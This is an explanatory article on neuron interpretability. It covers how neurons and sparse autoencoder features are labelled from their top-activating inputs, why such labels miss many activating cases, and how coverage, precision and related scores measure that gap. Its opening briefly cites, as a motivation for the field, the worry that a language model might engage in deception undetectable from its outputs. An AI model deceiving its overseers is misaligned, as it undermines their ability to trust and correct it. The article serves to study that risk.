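# Partial Explanations of Neurons: Describing a Neuron from Only Some of the Inputs That Activate It

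## How neurons are explained and why the explanation is often partial

An artificial neural network computes its output with many small units called neurons. For each input, a neuron outputs a number called its activation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, try to explain individual neurons with a phrase, a formula or a weighted list of concepts that describes when the neuron is active. One reason for this work, according to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), is that it may be hard to tell from a language model's outputs alone whether the model uses biased heuristics or engages in deception.

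A partial explanation fits only some of the inputs that activate a neuron. Analysts can easily write one because they usually work from a handful of inputs, often those with the highest activation, while the neuron may be active on thousands more.

### Neurons, activations and thresholds

What counts as a neuron depends on the network. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey by Feldhus and Kopf, defines a language-model neuron as one intermediate dimension of a feed-forward layer. The layer multiplies its representation of a token by a weight matrix and applies a nonlinear function to the result, and each column of the matrix yields one neuron. In an image network, a neuron is often a channel, which outputs a map of numbers, one for each location in the image. Analysts who want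 a single activation per image take the mean or maximum of the map.

An activating case is an input, or part of one, on which the neuron's activation exceeds some threshold. Feldhus and Kopf count any positive activation, but this choice is a convention, and activations have no common scale. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) needed a threshold of 0.1 for units from one language model and 100 for units from another.

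Neuron 136 in a late layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, illustrates the difficulty. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that it activates most strongly on pictures of snow and skiing, and less strongly on pictures of dogs and similar animals. They divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into eight equal bands and found far fewer images in the upper bands than in the lower ones. This skew is typical, so the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly come from the part of its activation range with the fewest inputs.

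For text, Feldhus and Kopf draw a schematic neuron whose most strongly activating excerpts include "My strongest childhood memories are", "One of the most rewarding aspects of my career", and one expressing deep appreciation for the power of science. The neuron's description, "Personal experiences or opinions", is reasonable, but "warm or appreciative language" would fit these three excerpts about as well.

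### The usual recipe

To explain a neuron, researchers run the network on a dataset, record the neuron's activation on every input, keep the few inputs that activate it most, and name what they share. The name can come from a person, a search through a list of labels, or a language model.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this for image networks. For each neuron, they chose a threshold *T* that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of locations across all images. The locations above *T* form a mask. They compared this mask with hand-drawn masks for 1,197 concepts and scored each concept by intersection over union (the area both masks cover, divided by the area at least one covers). The concept with the best score became the neuron's label. Although the method runs on all the images, the label is meant to explain only the top 0.5% of activations.

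Later methods used whole images, and fewer of them. According to Oikarinen and Weng, MILAN (2022), in which a neural network writes the description, uses the 15 images that activate a neuron most, and CLIP-Dissect (2023), which relies on a model of images and text, uses 100. Those are 0.03% and 0.2% of a dataset of 50,000 images. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) applied this approach to text in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, giving GPT-4 the five excerpts that activated a neuron most and asking it for an explanation.

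These methods are now historical, and much current work explains a different kind of unit. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of units, only a few of which may be active at once. Each unit, called a sparse autoencoder feature, is computed from many neurons and meant to represent one concept. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt layer outputs of 2,048 numbers from 1,048,576 features, with at most 100 active on any token. Researchers explain features much as they explain neurons, so the weaknesses of the recipe apply to features too.

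Current selections of activating inputs are still small. Van der Ben and colleagues use the ten highest-activating sequences, which they call standard, at 32 tokens each. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses at most five top samples. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses a baseline called MaxAct*, which draws 15 inputs at random from a feature's 1,000 highest activations. It also cites earlier work in which using more than five to ten top samples brought little improvement. That finding supports small samples less than it seems to, because if the top samples resemble one another, more of them will add little, no matter how much could be learned from inputs with lower activations.

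Zhuo and colleagues found that the top contexts for a feature were often highly similar, which biased the language model that wrote the explanations towards the literal wording they shared. They therefore supplied the top five contexts plus five drawn at random from the remaining activations. This mix is better than in the older methods, but ten contexts are still very few. An average feature can be active on about 143,000 tokens, given up to 100 active features per token and 1.5 billion tokens of text.

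### The case for top activations

There are decent reasons to start with the inputs that activate a neuron most. Finding them takes one pass over the data and needs no labels, and they are often the clearest examples. Oikarinen and Weng cite work by Zimmermann and colleagues in which people could often understand a neuron's very highest activations but quickly had difficulty with a larger part of its activation range.

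A neuron's weakest activations may contain little to describe. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, searched for labels at several levels of activation. In networks whose units output zero in place of negative values, the search mostly returned generic labels for the weakest activations, such as "black or blue or grey". It returned the same kind of label for untrained networks, so these labels probably result from the search method and not from anything the neuron has learned.

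Other ways of choosing examples have drawbacks too. Van der Ben and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which explanations from top examples alone were concise and specific but missed much of the activation range. Random sampling produced explanations that covered more varied contexts, while sampling evenly across activation levels could make explanations too broad. An analyst who wants a specific first hypothesis may reasonably prefer the top examples, provided they then test it on other data.

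### Why explanations leave cases out

The most obvious reason explanations are partial is that they use only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. La Rosa and colleagues argue that an arbitrarily high activation threshold gives only a partial view of a neuron, and they found that changing the threshold changed the kinds of labels produced. For example, the top 15 images for neuron 136 include snow but no dogs. Sampling from lower activations fixes this problem, but not several others.

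An explanation may be partial because the neuron has unrelated triggers. In La Rosa and colleagues' study, neuron 368 of a smaller image network responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks, each in a different range of activation. No single natural phrase covers all three, however good the sample. The different ranges also make the mixture harder to notice. If the triggers were equally strong, a list of the inputs that activate the neuron most would show them together, but here the list can look as if the neuron has only one trigger.

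A graded response can leave a similar gap in an explanation for a different reason. Neuron 455 in the same study responds to streets at every activation level, but in more specific contexts as the activation rises. An explanation based only on its highest activations would be too narrow, even though the neuron has no second meaning. A more general phrase would fix this, whereas neuron 368 needs a list.

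The dataset also limits the examples, because ranking can only find inputs that the dataset contains. Van der Ben and colleagues tested 258 features that were active on a sample of the Pile, the large text collection on which the autoencoder had learned its features. On at least one of three other samples (cleaned web text, Wikipedia and computer code), 68 of the 258 had no activating examples. Even in the Pile sample, which held 10,000 short sequences, 115 of the 258 had fewer than ten activating sequences. The "top ten" for those 115 included every activating sequence available, so any gap in the examples came from the text collection rather than the ranking.

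A fixed list of concepts limits the explanation even when the data are rich. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron will not score well if the concept it matches is missing from their labelled dataset, and *CoSy* (2024) raises the same limitation. In one example, a person had described a neuron as responding to horizontal lines, and the search returned "crosswalk". If the person was right, the label leaves out horizontal lines that appear anywhere else. Human raters also checked the labels on neurons whose meaning people could agree on. They accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network, but only 37% in the first. According to Bau and colleagues, the available colours and textures were good matches for only a minority of neurons in that first layer.

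Language models that write free text are not tied to a list, but they are told to be brief. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* asks for one short sentence. Van der Ben and colleagues ask for one or two sentences, or in one condition for at most ten words, and tell the model to focus on the pattern common to all the examples. Bau and colleagues set a similar limit in *Network Dissection*, keeping only the top-ranked concept even though they noted that a neuron might detect several. A short phrase for neuron 136 has to leave out the dogs, leave out the snow, or be vague enough to cover both. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that a neuron's behaviour may be too complex to describe succinctly, or may follow a concept for which people have no word.

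### Two kinds of error

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that refer to some concept. This claim can be wrong in two ways, and a single explanation can be wrong in both. An explanation may omit inputs that activate the neuron, as "skiing" does for neuron 136, which also activates on dogs. It may also include inputs that don't activate the neuron, as "skiing" would if neuron 136 stayed near zero on some photographs of skiers.

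A neuron's top examples are poor evidence of whether its label leaves out some inputs that activate it or covers inputs that don't. The inputs left out activate the neuron less strongly, so they fall outside the selection, as do inputs that don't activate it at all. This limits what the human check in *Network Dissection* can establish. Raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and judged whether the label described most of those regions. They could catch a label that misdescribed the strongest activations, but they couldn't see whether it left out weaker ones or also fit inputs that don't activate the neuron.

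Fixing one error often makes the other worse. Replacing "skiing" with "outdoor scenes" covers many of the dogs, but also many beaches and car parks that may not activate the neuron. Explanations do seem to tend towards vague phrases. Bills and colleagues report that a member of their team noticed early on that the explanations were too broad.

Intersection over union penalises both errors in a single number, so it does not show which one occurred. The threshold for a match can also be low. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector of a concept when the score exceeded 0.04. If the neuron's mask and the concept's mask are the same size, they need to share only about 8% of their area, so more than nine-tenths of the neuron's strongest activations could fall outside the concept.

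Coverage and precision measure the errors separately. Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of activating cases that the explanation describes. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation on which the neuron is active. Both depend on the activation threshold. If the threshold is high enough, the dogs no longer count as activating cases of neuron 136, so "skiing" does not omit them. At a threshold of zero they do count, so "skiing" is a partial explanation.

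## How coverage is measured and what a sample can prove

The figures in this example are invented, with neuron 136 in mind. A neuron in an image network is active on 1,000 of 100,000 images, of which 400 show skiing, 350 show dogs and 250 show other things. An analyst explains the neuron as "skiing". The dataset contains 500 skiing images, so the explanation also fits 100 images on which the neuron is inactive. These figures are enough to calculate all the common scores and see how a partial explanation does on each.

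### Six scores for one explanation

Every image belongs to one of four groups:

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| "Skiing" fits | 400 | 100 |
| "Skiing" does not fit | 600 | 98,900 |

The explanation "skiing" fits 400 of the 1,000 images that activate the neuron, so its coverage is 0.40. The neuron is active on 400 of the 500 skiing images, so the explanation's precision is 0.80. The explanation correctly predicts activation for most skiing images, but it leaves out the other 600 images that activate the neuron.

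Some scores combine coverage and precision. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Here it equals 2 × 400 ÷ (1,000 + 500) = 0.53. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the 400 images in both sets by the 1,100 in at least one, which gives 0.36. The two scores always rank explanations in the same order because F1 = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025).

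Like intersection over union, F1 doesn't show whether an explanation is too narrow or too broad. Suppose a broader label fits 2,000 images, and the neuron is active on 800 of them. The label's coverage is 0.80 and its precision is 0.40, the reverse of "skiing". Yet both labels have an F1 of 0.53 and an intersection over union of 0.36. An analyst who wants to know whether an explanation is partial needs to measure coverage separately.

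Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here, one list holds the neuron's activations, and the other holds a 1 for each image that fits the explanation and a 0 for each that doesn't. The calculation subtracts each list's mean from its entries, multiplies the paired results, and divides their average by the product of the two standard deviations. If we also convert every activation to a 1 or a 0, the correlation for "skiing" is 0.56.

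Accuracy is the share of images for which the explanation correctly predicts whether the neuron is active. "Skiing" scores 99.3%, but a useless explanation that fits no image would still score 99.0%, because the neuron is inactive on 99,000 images.

All these figures count weak and strong activations equally. Suppose the mean activation is 4 on the skiing images that activate the neuron, 1 on the dog images and 0.8 on the rest. Skiing then contributes 1,600 of a total activation of 2,150, or 74%, although it makes up only 40% of the activating cases. Which percentage matters more depends on whether weak activations have much effect on the rest of the network, which neither percentage measures.

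Correlation is sensitive to this difference in strength. If each activating image has the mean activation of its group, the correlation between "skiing" and the raw activations is 0.86, up from 0.56. A paper could accurately report a correlation of 0.86 for an explanation that leaves out 60% of the activating cases.

### Different names for the same two quantities

Results in the literature are hard to compare partly because researchers swap the meanings of "precision" and "recall". Oikarinen and colleagues trace this to a choice of viewpoint. If the explanation is treated as a prediction and the neuron's activity as the truth, the standard statistical name for coverage is recall. If the neuron is instead treated as a classifier and the concept as the truth, the same fraction is called precision. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, published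 the same year by the same three researchers (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), takes the second viewpoint, so its "precision" means coverage and its "recall" means precision in the first sense.

Feature sensitivity is similar to precision, but measuring it doesn't require an explanation. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define it as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples. They give a language model some of those examples, ask for new texts like them, and count how many activate the feature. Precision can be low because the explanation is too broad or because the feature responds erratically to what it seems to represent, but a broad explanation can't lower feature sensitivity.

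The table groups the names by the question they answer.

| Question | Name | Used by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of activating cases does the explanation describe? (coverage) | Recall | Oikarinen and colleagues | Pixels, tokens or whole inputs, depending on the data |
| | Recall | *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* | Words or phrases, by their most active token |
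| | Precision | Yan and colleagues | Whole images |
| | Activation coverage | La Rosa and colleagues | Pixels |
| | Explanation coverage | La Rosa and colleagues | Whole images |
| On what share of fitting cases is the neuron active? (precision) | Precision | Oikarinen and colleagues | Pixels, tokens or whole inputs, depending on the data |
| | Precision | *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* | Words or phrases, by their most active token |
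| | Recall | Yan and colleagues | Whole images |
| | Detection accuracy | La Rosa and colleagues | Pixels |
| | Sample coverage | La Rosa and colleagues | Whole images |
| On what share of similar inputs is the feature active? | Feature sensitivity | Tian and colleagues | Whole generated texts |

Despite its name, "sample coverage" is a form of precision, because its denominator is the images that contain the concept. All four measures from La Rosa and colleagues apply to one range of activations at a time, so an analyst can compare coverage at high and low activation.

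Counting pixels instead of images can change a score considerably. Suppose each of the 1,000 activating images has 1,000 active pixels, and in the skiing images half of those are on the skier and half on the snow behind. Explanation coverage is still 0.40, because one active pixel on the skier is enough for an image to count. Activation coverage is only 0.20, because 200,000 of the million active pixels are on skiers. The pixel count is stricter, but it is debatable whether the snow should count against "skiing."

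The same issue arises with text. A neuron might be active on only one token in each sentence about skiing. An explanation meant to fit whole sentences then scores well if each sentence counts once, but badly if every token counts. Network Dissection counts pixels, OpenAI's 2023 method counts tokens, and people who rate images usually judge whole inputs, so their scores are not directly comparable.

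### Testing the scores themselves

Researchers have often chosen among these scores without giving reasons. Oikarinen and colleagues found that nearly all the evaluations in 19 earlier studies fit one scheme, which they call NeuronEval. Each evaluation compares a list of the neuron's activations with a list of how well each input fits the explanation. The studies differ in the score, the source of the second list (people, a labelled dataset or a model), the unit of counting, and the dataset.

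Two tests check a score by altering the best available label for a neuron, and a sound score should fall in both. The missing labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates an explanation that is too specific. The extra labels test adds the label to random inputs until twice as many have it, which imitates an explanation that is too general.

Applied to "skiing", the first test leaves 250 labelled images, 200 of which activate the neuron. The second produces 1,000 labelled images, about 403 of which activate it, including a few random additions that happen to show dogs or something else that activates the neuron.

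| Score | "Skiing" | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Intersection over union | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Correlation (active or inactive) | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 99.15% | 98.8% |

Making a label too general doesn't lower its coverage, and making it too specific doesn't lower its precision. Accuracy falls in both cases, but by too little to notice, and this problem is worse for neurons that activate less often. If a label matches a neuron perfectly, removing half of the inputs it covers lowers accuracy by half the neuron's activation frequency. For a neuron active on one input in a thousand, the drop is 0.0005.

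Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real units from vision and language models in eight settings. They also simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly and were active on between one in 10,000 and about half of all inputs. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in every test. Five of the 18 metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and AUPRC, which is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off for fitting the concept changes. Recall fell for 99% of the real neurons when labels were missing and for none when there were extra labels.

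The errors in real explanations may not be random, so the tests were repeated on image classes with real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The same five metrics passed.

A separate experiment tested how well each metric separated correct explanations from incorrect ones, using units whose correct concept was known, mostly the final units of image classifiers. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, while recall scored 0.67. Cosine similarity was a close second, but when 1 was added to every activation of one set of neurons, its performance on that set dropped almost to zero, although what the neurons responded to had not changed. Correlation is therefore the better choice of the two. The paper warns that final units may differ from the hidden neurons that most research tries to explain, and that passing its tests is necessary for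 a good metric but not sufficient.

The tests show that a score falls when a good label gets worse, but not how high the score should be before an analyst can call an explanation complete. The correlation of 0.86 for "skiing" suggests that no single threshold would work.

### Why top activations make poor tests

In NeuronEval's terms, a human check that uses only top activations, like the one in Network Dissection, measures recall with a very high activation threshold. If the top 100 images for the invented neuron all show skiing, the labels "skiing" and "photograph" would both score 1.00, although the coverage of "skiing" over all activating cases is 0.40.

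Recall can fail to detect a partial explanation if it is computed only on top activations, even though it passes the missing labels test. That test removes labels at random, so it removes about half the labels on the top images too, and the score drops. The dogs in the example all rank below the top 100, so leaving them out of the explanation doesn't change the score.

Adding random inputs to a sample of top activations helps only partly. OpenAI's 2023 method scored explanations on a mixture of top activations and random excerpts. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 drawn at random. In the extra labels test, correlation fell for only 60% of real neurons, compared with 99.9% when the sample wasn't weighted towards the top.

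To see why, suppose we test the explanation of the invented neuron on 25 of the neuron's top 100 images and 25 random images from the full 100,000. The explanation is right about all the top images and wrong about only 700 of the 100,000: the 600 activating images it leaves out and the 100 skiing images that don't activate the neuron. The chance that 25 random draws avoid all 700 is 0.993 to the power of 25, or about 84%. So an explanation with a coverage of 0.40 would get all 50 images right in about five tests out of six.

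*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which audited OpenAI's explanations for the language model GPT-2 XL, makes a similar argument about precision. If a neuron is active only on "2000" but its explanation is "2000 and 2001", precision is 0.50 when the two years are equally common in the test set. OpenAI's score used five top excerpts and five random ones, so it can reveal the error only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a share *n* of excerpts contain it, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *n*)⁵, or roughly 5*n* for small *n*. The 100 inactive images in the skiing example are 0.1% of the total, so five random draws would include one of them about once in 200 tests.

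Both failures come from sampling at random from the whole dataset, where activating cases are rare. Measuring coverage requires a random sample of the activating cases, and measuring precision requires one of the inputs that fit the explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring the two separately, for example with human ratings for coverage and generated inputs for precision, and then combining the results. Generated inputs alone can't measure coverage, because inputs made to fit "skiing" can't show whether the neuron also activates on dogs.

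### What a random sample of activating cases can prove

If an analyst draws 20 activating cases at random and the explanation fits all of them, that limits how much the explanation can plausibly leave out, but doesn't prove that it fits every activating case.

Let *u* be the share of activating cases that the explanation leaves out. Each random draw fits the explanation with probability 1 − *u*, so 20 draws all fit with probability (1 − *u*)²⁰. If all 20 fit, the analyst can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of *u* for which this would happen less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − *u*)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. The explanation may therefore still leave out up to about 14% of the activating cases.

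By the same calculation, it takes 59 cases, all of which fit, to bring the limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. When every case fits, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

Finding a serious omission takes far fewer cases. If the explanation "skiing" has a coverage of 0.40, the chance that five random activating cases all fit it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The chance that 20 all fit is about one in 90 million. If eight of the 20 fit, the estimated coverage is 0.40, with a 95% interval from about 0.19 to 0.64. This interval is wide, but it is enough to show that the explanation is partial.

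The top 20 activations give no such limit, even if the explanation fits all of them. The calculation assumes that every activating case is equally likely to be selected, but here the weaker cases have no chance. If the top 20 all show skiing, the analyst knows only that "skiing" covers at least 20 of the 1,000 activating cases, so its coverage could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. Looking at more top activations helps only because the analyst has then checked more of the 1,000 cases.

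The 14% limit applies only to the dataset the cases came from and the threshold that defines an activating case. It also assumes that the judgments of fit are correct and that the analyst settled the explanation before drawing the cases. An explanation written to fit the 20 examples would fit them even if it missed many other cases.

The last condition matters for methods that search a list of concepts. The longer the list, the more likely it is that some label fits all 20 cases by luck. Yan and colleagues apply a standard correction, dividing the permitted error probability by the number of concepts on the list. For the 1,197 concepts of Network Dissection, this lowers it from 5% to 0.004%. If the method used the same 20 cases to pick its label from that list, a label that fits all of them could still leave up to about 40% of the activating cases unexplained. Their theorem assumes a finite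 list, so it gives no guarantee for a language model that can write any sentence. In either case, the simple remedy is to test the finished explanation on fresh cases.

Their theorem also gives margins of error when the explanation fits only some of the cases. With probability 1 − δ, the measured score lies within √(ln(2/δ) / (2*m*)) of the true one, where *m* is the number of relevant inputs. All inputs are relevant for accuracy, only those that activate the neuron for coverage, and only those that fit the explanation for precision. If the 100,000 images are a random sample from some larger source, the 95% margin is about 0.004 for accuracy, 0.04 for coverage and 0.06 for precision. The margins for coverage and precision are wider because few of the images activate the neuron or fit the explanation.

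The score with the smallest margin is also the least informative. Yan and colleagues simulated a rare concept, present in one input per thousand, and found that accuracy settled on its true value fastest of the five scores they compared. The simulated neuron was active on 5% of inputs, and 0.09% of all inputs both contained the concept and activated the neuron. The concept's coverage was therefore about 0.02, while its accuracy was 95%. An analyst would learn almost nothing about that concept's fit from a precise estimate of accuracy.

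The theorem guarantees that, given enough data, the label a method selects is nearly as good as the best one on its list, but even the best label may be a poor explanation. If the best label is "skiing", the method can be right to select it even though it leaves 60% of the activating cases unexplained.

### The cost of labels

Measuring coverage on random activating cases takes little work, since a person can label 20 of them as quickly as 20 top activations. Scores that depend on all the inputs require much more labelling. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that labelling a whole dataset for one neuron and one explanation costs about $600, with three raters per input.

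Labelling a small random part of the dataset often fails because most concepts are rare. "Skiing" fits 0.5% of the invented dataset, so 100 random images contain no skiing about 61% of the time, which makes the correlation impossible to estimate. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which draws the most informative inputs more often and corrects for this afterwards. An image-and-text model called SigLIP gives a rough estimate of which images fit the explanation, and the method favours images that have a high activation and seem to fit. It then multiplies each result by the image's probability under plain random sampling, divided by its actual probability of selection, so an image that was 100 times more likely to be drawn counts for one hundredth as much.

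Top-and-random sampling lacks this correction. With it, the estimates reached a similar error to plain random sampling with about 30 times fewer labels, both in simulations and in a trial with paid raters on five ResNet-50 neurons. Drawing images by activation alone worked less well, but still much better than drawing them uniformly.

Raters also got about 13% of labels wrong in that trial. When a concept is rare, false positives can far outnumber correct ones. At that error rate, one rater labelling the whole invented dataset would correctly mark 435 images as skiing and wrongly mark about 12,900 others. The researchers reduced this problem by combining several ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was, which cut the number of ratings needed by roughly a further factor of five. In the simple test with 20 activating cases, the same error rate means a single rater would get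 two or three wrong on average.

Importance sampling estimates correlation efficiently, but it isn't a good way to discover what an explanation leaves out. If SigLIP labelled the invented dataset perfectly and every activating image had its group's mean activation, about 99% of the draws would be skiing images that activate the neuron. A rater would see a dog about once in a thousand draws, so they would have little chance of noticing that the neuron responds to dogs, even though the estimated correlation would be accurate. A random sample of activating cases is better for finding such omissions.

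### What maximally activating images can prove

Feature visualization constructs a synthetic image instead of selecting top activations from a dataset. It adjusts the image step by step until the neuron is as active as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked what such an image could guarantee about the neuron's activation on other images.

In the formal setup, an image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the neuron is a function *f* that turns each image into an activation between 0 and 1. The analyst receives an image with the highest possible activation, an image with the lowest, and both activation values. This is more than real methods provide, since they only approximate these extremes. The analyst may then use any rule to predict the activation on every other image.

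An analyst who always predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any function *f*, there is another function *f′* with the same two extreme images and the same two values, on which the rule's largest error is at least half the range. Because the analyst can't tell *f* from *f′*, they can't know whether the rule's predictions are accurate.

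The strength of this result depends on what the analyst already knows about the function. The theorem holds if the function can be anything, if it must be a neural network, or if it must be a network that minimises its average error on some set of data. It also holds if the function consists of flat pieces joined together, or if it never decreases (or never increases) as the inputs rise. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the error drops to a quarter of the range, so knowing that the function is convex may help a little. A second theorem shows that in all these cases, including convex functions, the analyst can't even reliably say whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

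A known limit on how quickly the activation can change from one image to another helps only if the limit is small. Geirhos and colleagues found a guarantee of exact prediction only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single number. The second case excludes images, which contain many thousands of numbers.

The result covers synthetic images, but the paper outlines an argument that it extends to top activations from a dataset. The skiing example shows why. A second neuron could have the same activations on every skiing image and not activate on anything else. Both neurons would then have the same top 100 images. "Skiing" would cover all the cases that activate the second neuron but only 40% of those that activate the first, and studying those 100 images could not show which neuron is which.

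The theorem describes the worst case. It concerns the largest error over all possible images, so a single bad image is enough, even a pattern of noise that no camera would produce. The condition about trained networks is also weak, because it allows any training data, however strange. Ordinary training on photographs may well rule out many of the functions *f′* that the proof relies on. The theorem therefore shows that a neuron's maximally activating images alone can't exclude the possibility that it differs from what they suggest, but not that real neurons usually do. In experiments, Geirhos and colleagues found that visualizations can mislead people about how a network processes natural images.

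Twenty randomly drawn activating cases can put an upper bound on the share of activating cases that an explanation leaves out. This bound assumes that the draws were random, but it assumes nothing about what kind of function the neuron computes. The theorem still applies to random cases, since they can't guarantee the neuron's activation on any particular image either.

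## What the same neuron responds to at high, middle and low activation

A coverage score for all of a neuron's activating cases doesn't show at which activation levels an explanation misses cases. The explanation may fit the strong activations and miss the weak ones, as "skiing" does in the invented example, or it may miss some at every level. To find out which, an analyst can divide the neuron's activations into ranges and explain each range separately. For image networks, the method that does this was developed from an earlier one that looked only at the top activations.

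### From one concept to a formula

Network Dissection describes each neuron with a single concept. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allows several concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. Its search scores each concept by intersection over union with the neuron's mask and keeps the ten best. It then combines those ten with further concepts, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length. For one neuron in the paper, "water" scores 0.14, "water OR river" scores 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scores 0.16.

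They applied this to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes, using 1,105 labelled concepts. The mean score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Sometimes the longer formula described the neuron differently. For example, Network Dissection labels neuron 106 "bullring", while the ten-concept formula lists tennis courts, baseball fields, volleyball courts and other sports grounds, and excludes football fields.

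A formula that joins seemingly unrelated concepts with OR can mean that the neuron has unrelated triggers, or just that the dataset has no label for what the concepts share. For example, one neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three contain vertical rails, which the dataset didn't label. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand with this in mind and judged 31% of them polysemantic, including one with the formula "operating room OR castle OR bathroom".

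Like Network Dissection, the formulas describe only the top 0.5% of activations, though in more detail.

### One formula for each of five ranges

Clustered Compositional Explanations, the method of La Rosa and colleagues, runs the same kind of search over the whole range of a neuron's activations:

1. Collect the neuron's non-zero activations at every location in every image of a labelled dataset.
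2. Divide these numbers into five groups with K-means, a standard algorithm that puts each number in the group whose mean is closest. The smallest and largest numbers in a group become the limits of a range.
3. For each range, make a mask of the locations where the activation falls between the limits.
4. For each mask, search for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest intersection over union.

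The result is five formulas per neuron. La Rosa and colleagues preferred K-means to a split by percentiles because a fixed split could divide the activations for one concept, such as cars, between two ranges, and the search might then miss that concept. K-means could also divide them, since it groups activations by value without using what is in the images. The team also chose to use five groups. With more, many labels repeated, and fewer than about 30% were new.

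The older search took more than an hour per neuron for a single range, so searching five ranges would have been impractical. The new search calculates an upper limit on each formula's score from the size and position of its concepts, and skips any formula whose limit is too low to matter. In a test on the top range, this cut the average number of formulas scored in full from about 39,700 to 129, and the time to under two minutes.

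The table gives averages for ResNet-18. Coverage and precision are computed over pixels, and each row's coverage is the share of active pixels *in that range* that the label covers. The last column gives the share of neurons that get a "default" label for the range, which the next part explains.

| Activations explained | Intersection over union | Coverage | Precision | Default labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
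| Top 0.5%, one concept (Network Dissection) | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 | |
| Top 0.5%, formula (Compositional Explanations) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |

The two older methods set out to explain only the top 0.5% of activations, and even there their labels miss about 85% of the pixels. Below that, coverage seems to improve steadily as activation falls, from 0.22 in the highest range to 0.54 in the lowest. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that a neuron's weakest activations are the easiest to explain, which is suspicious.

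### Are weak activations just noise?

One objection to studying the whole range is that weak activations are noise, so an explanation loses nothing by leaving them out. The best evidence for this is that 93% of neurons in the trained ResNet-18 had a "default label" in the lowest range. Default labels are generic colour labels that La Rosa and colleagues also got from untrained networks.

That makes the coverage of 0.54 nearly worthless. A label unrelated to a neuron's activations will still cover some of them by chance, in a share equal to the label's share of all the pixels in the dataset. So a coverage of 0.54 may only mean that colours like black, blue and grey take up about half of the pictures.

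By the same arithmetic, a coverage of 15% for the top activations is far better evidence about a neuron than 54% for the bottom ones. At the top, the formulas have a precision of 18%, and the activations they explain take up 0.5% of pixels. The label and the activations therefore overlap on 0.075% of pixels, which is 18% of the label's area, so the average label takes up about 0.4% of pixels. A label of that size would cover 0.4% of the top activations by chance, and the measured coverage is roughly 36 times higher. This ratio is only approximate because the figures are averages over many neurons.

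The objection is therefore mostly right about the lowest range. But a default label means only that the search found nothing better on its list of concepts, so the neuron may still be responding weakly to a texture or pattern that nobody labelled. If default labels are unrelated to the activations, their precision of 0.34 also estimates the share of pixels that fall in the lowest range, about a third of the dataset. That is too much activity to dismiss without checking whether the network uses it, and removing it does change some of the network's predictions.

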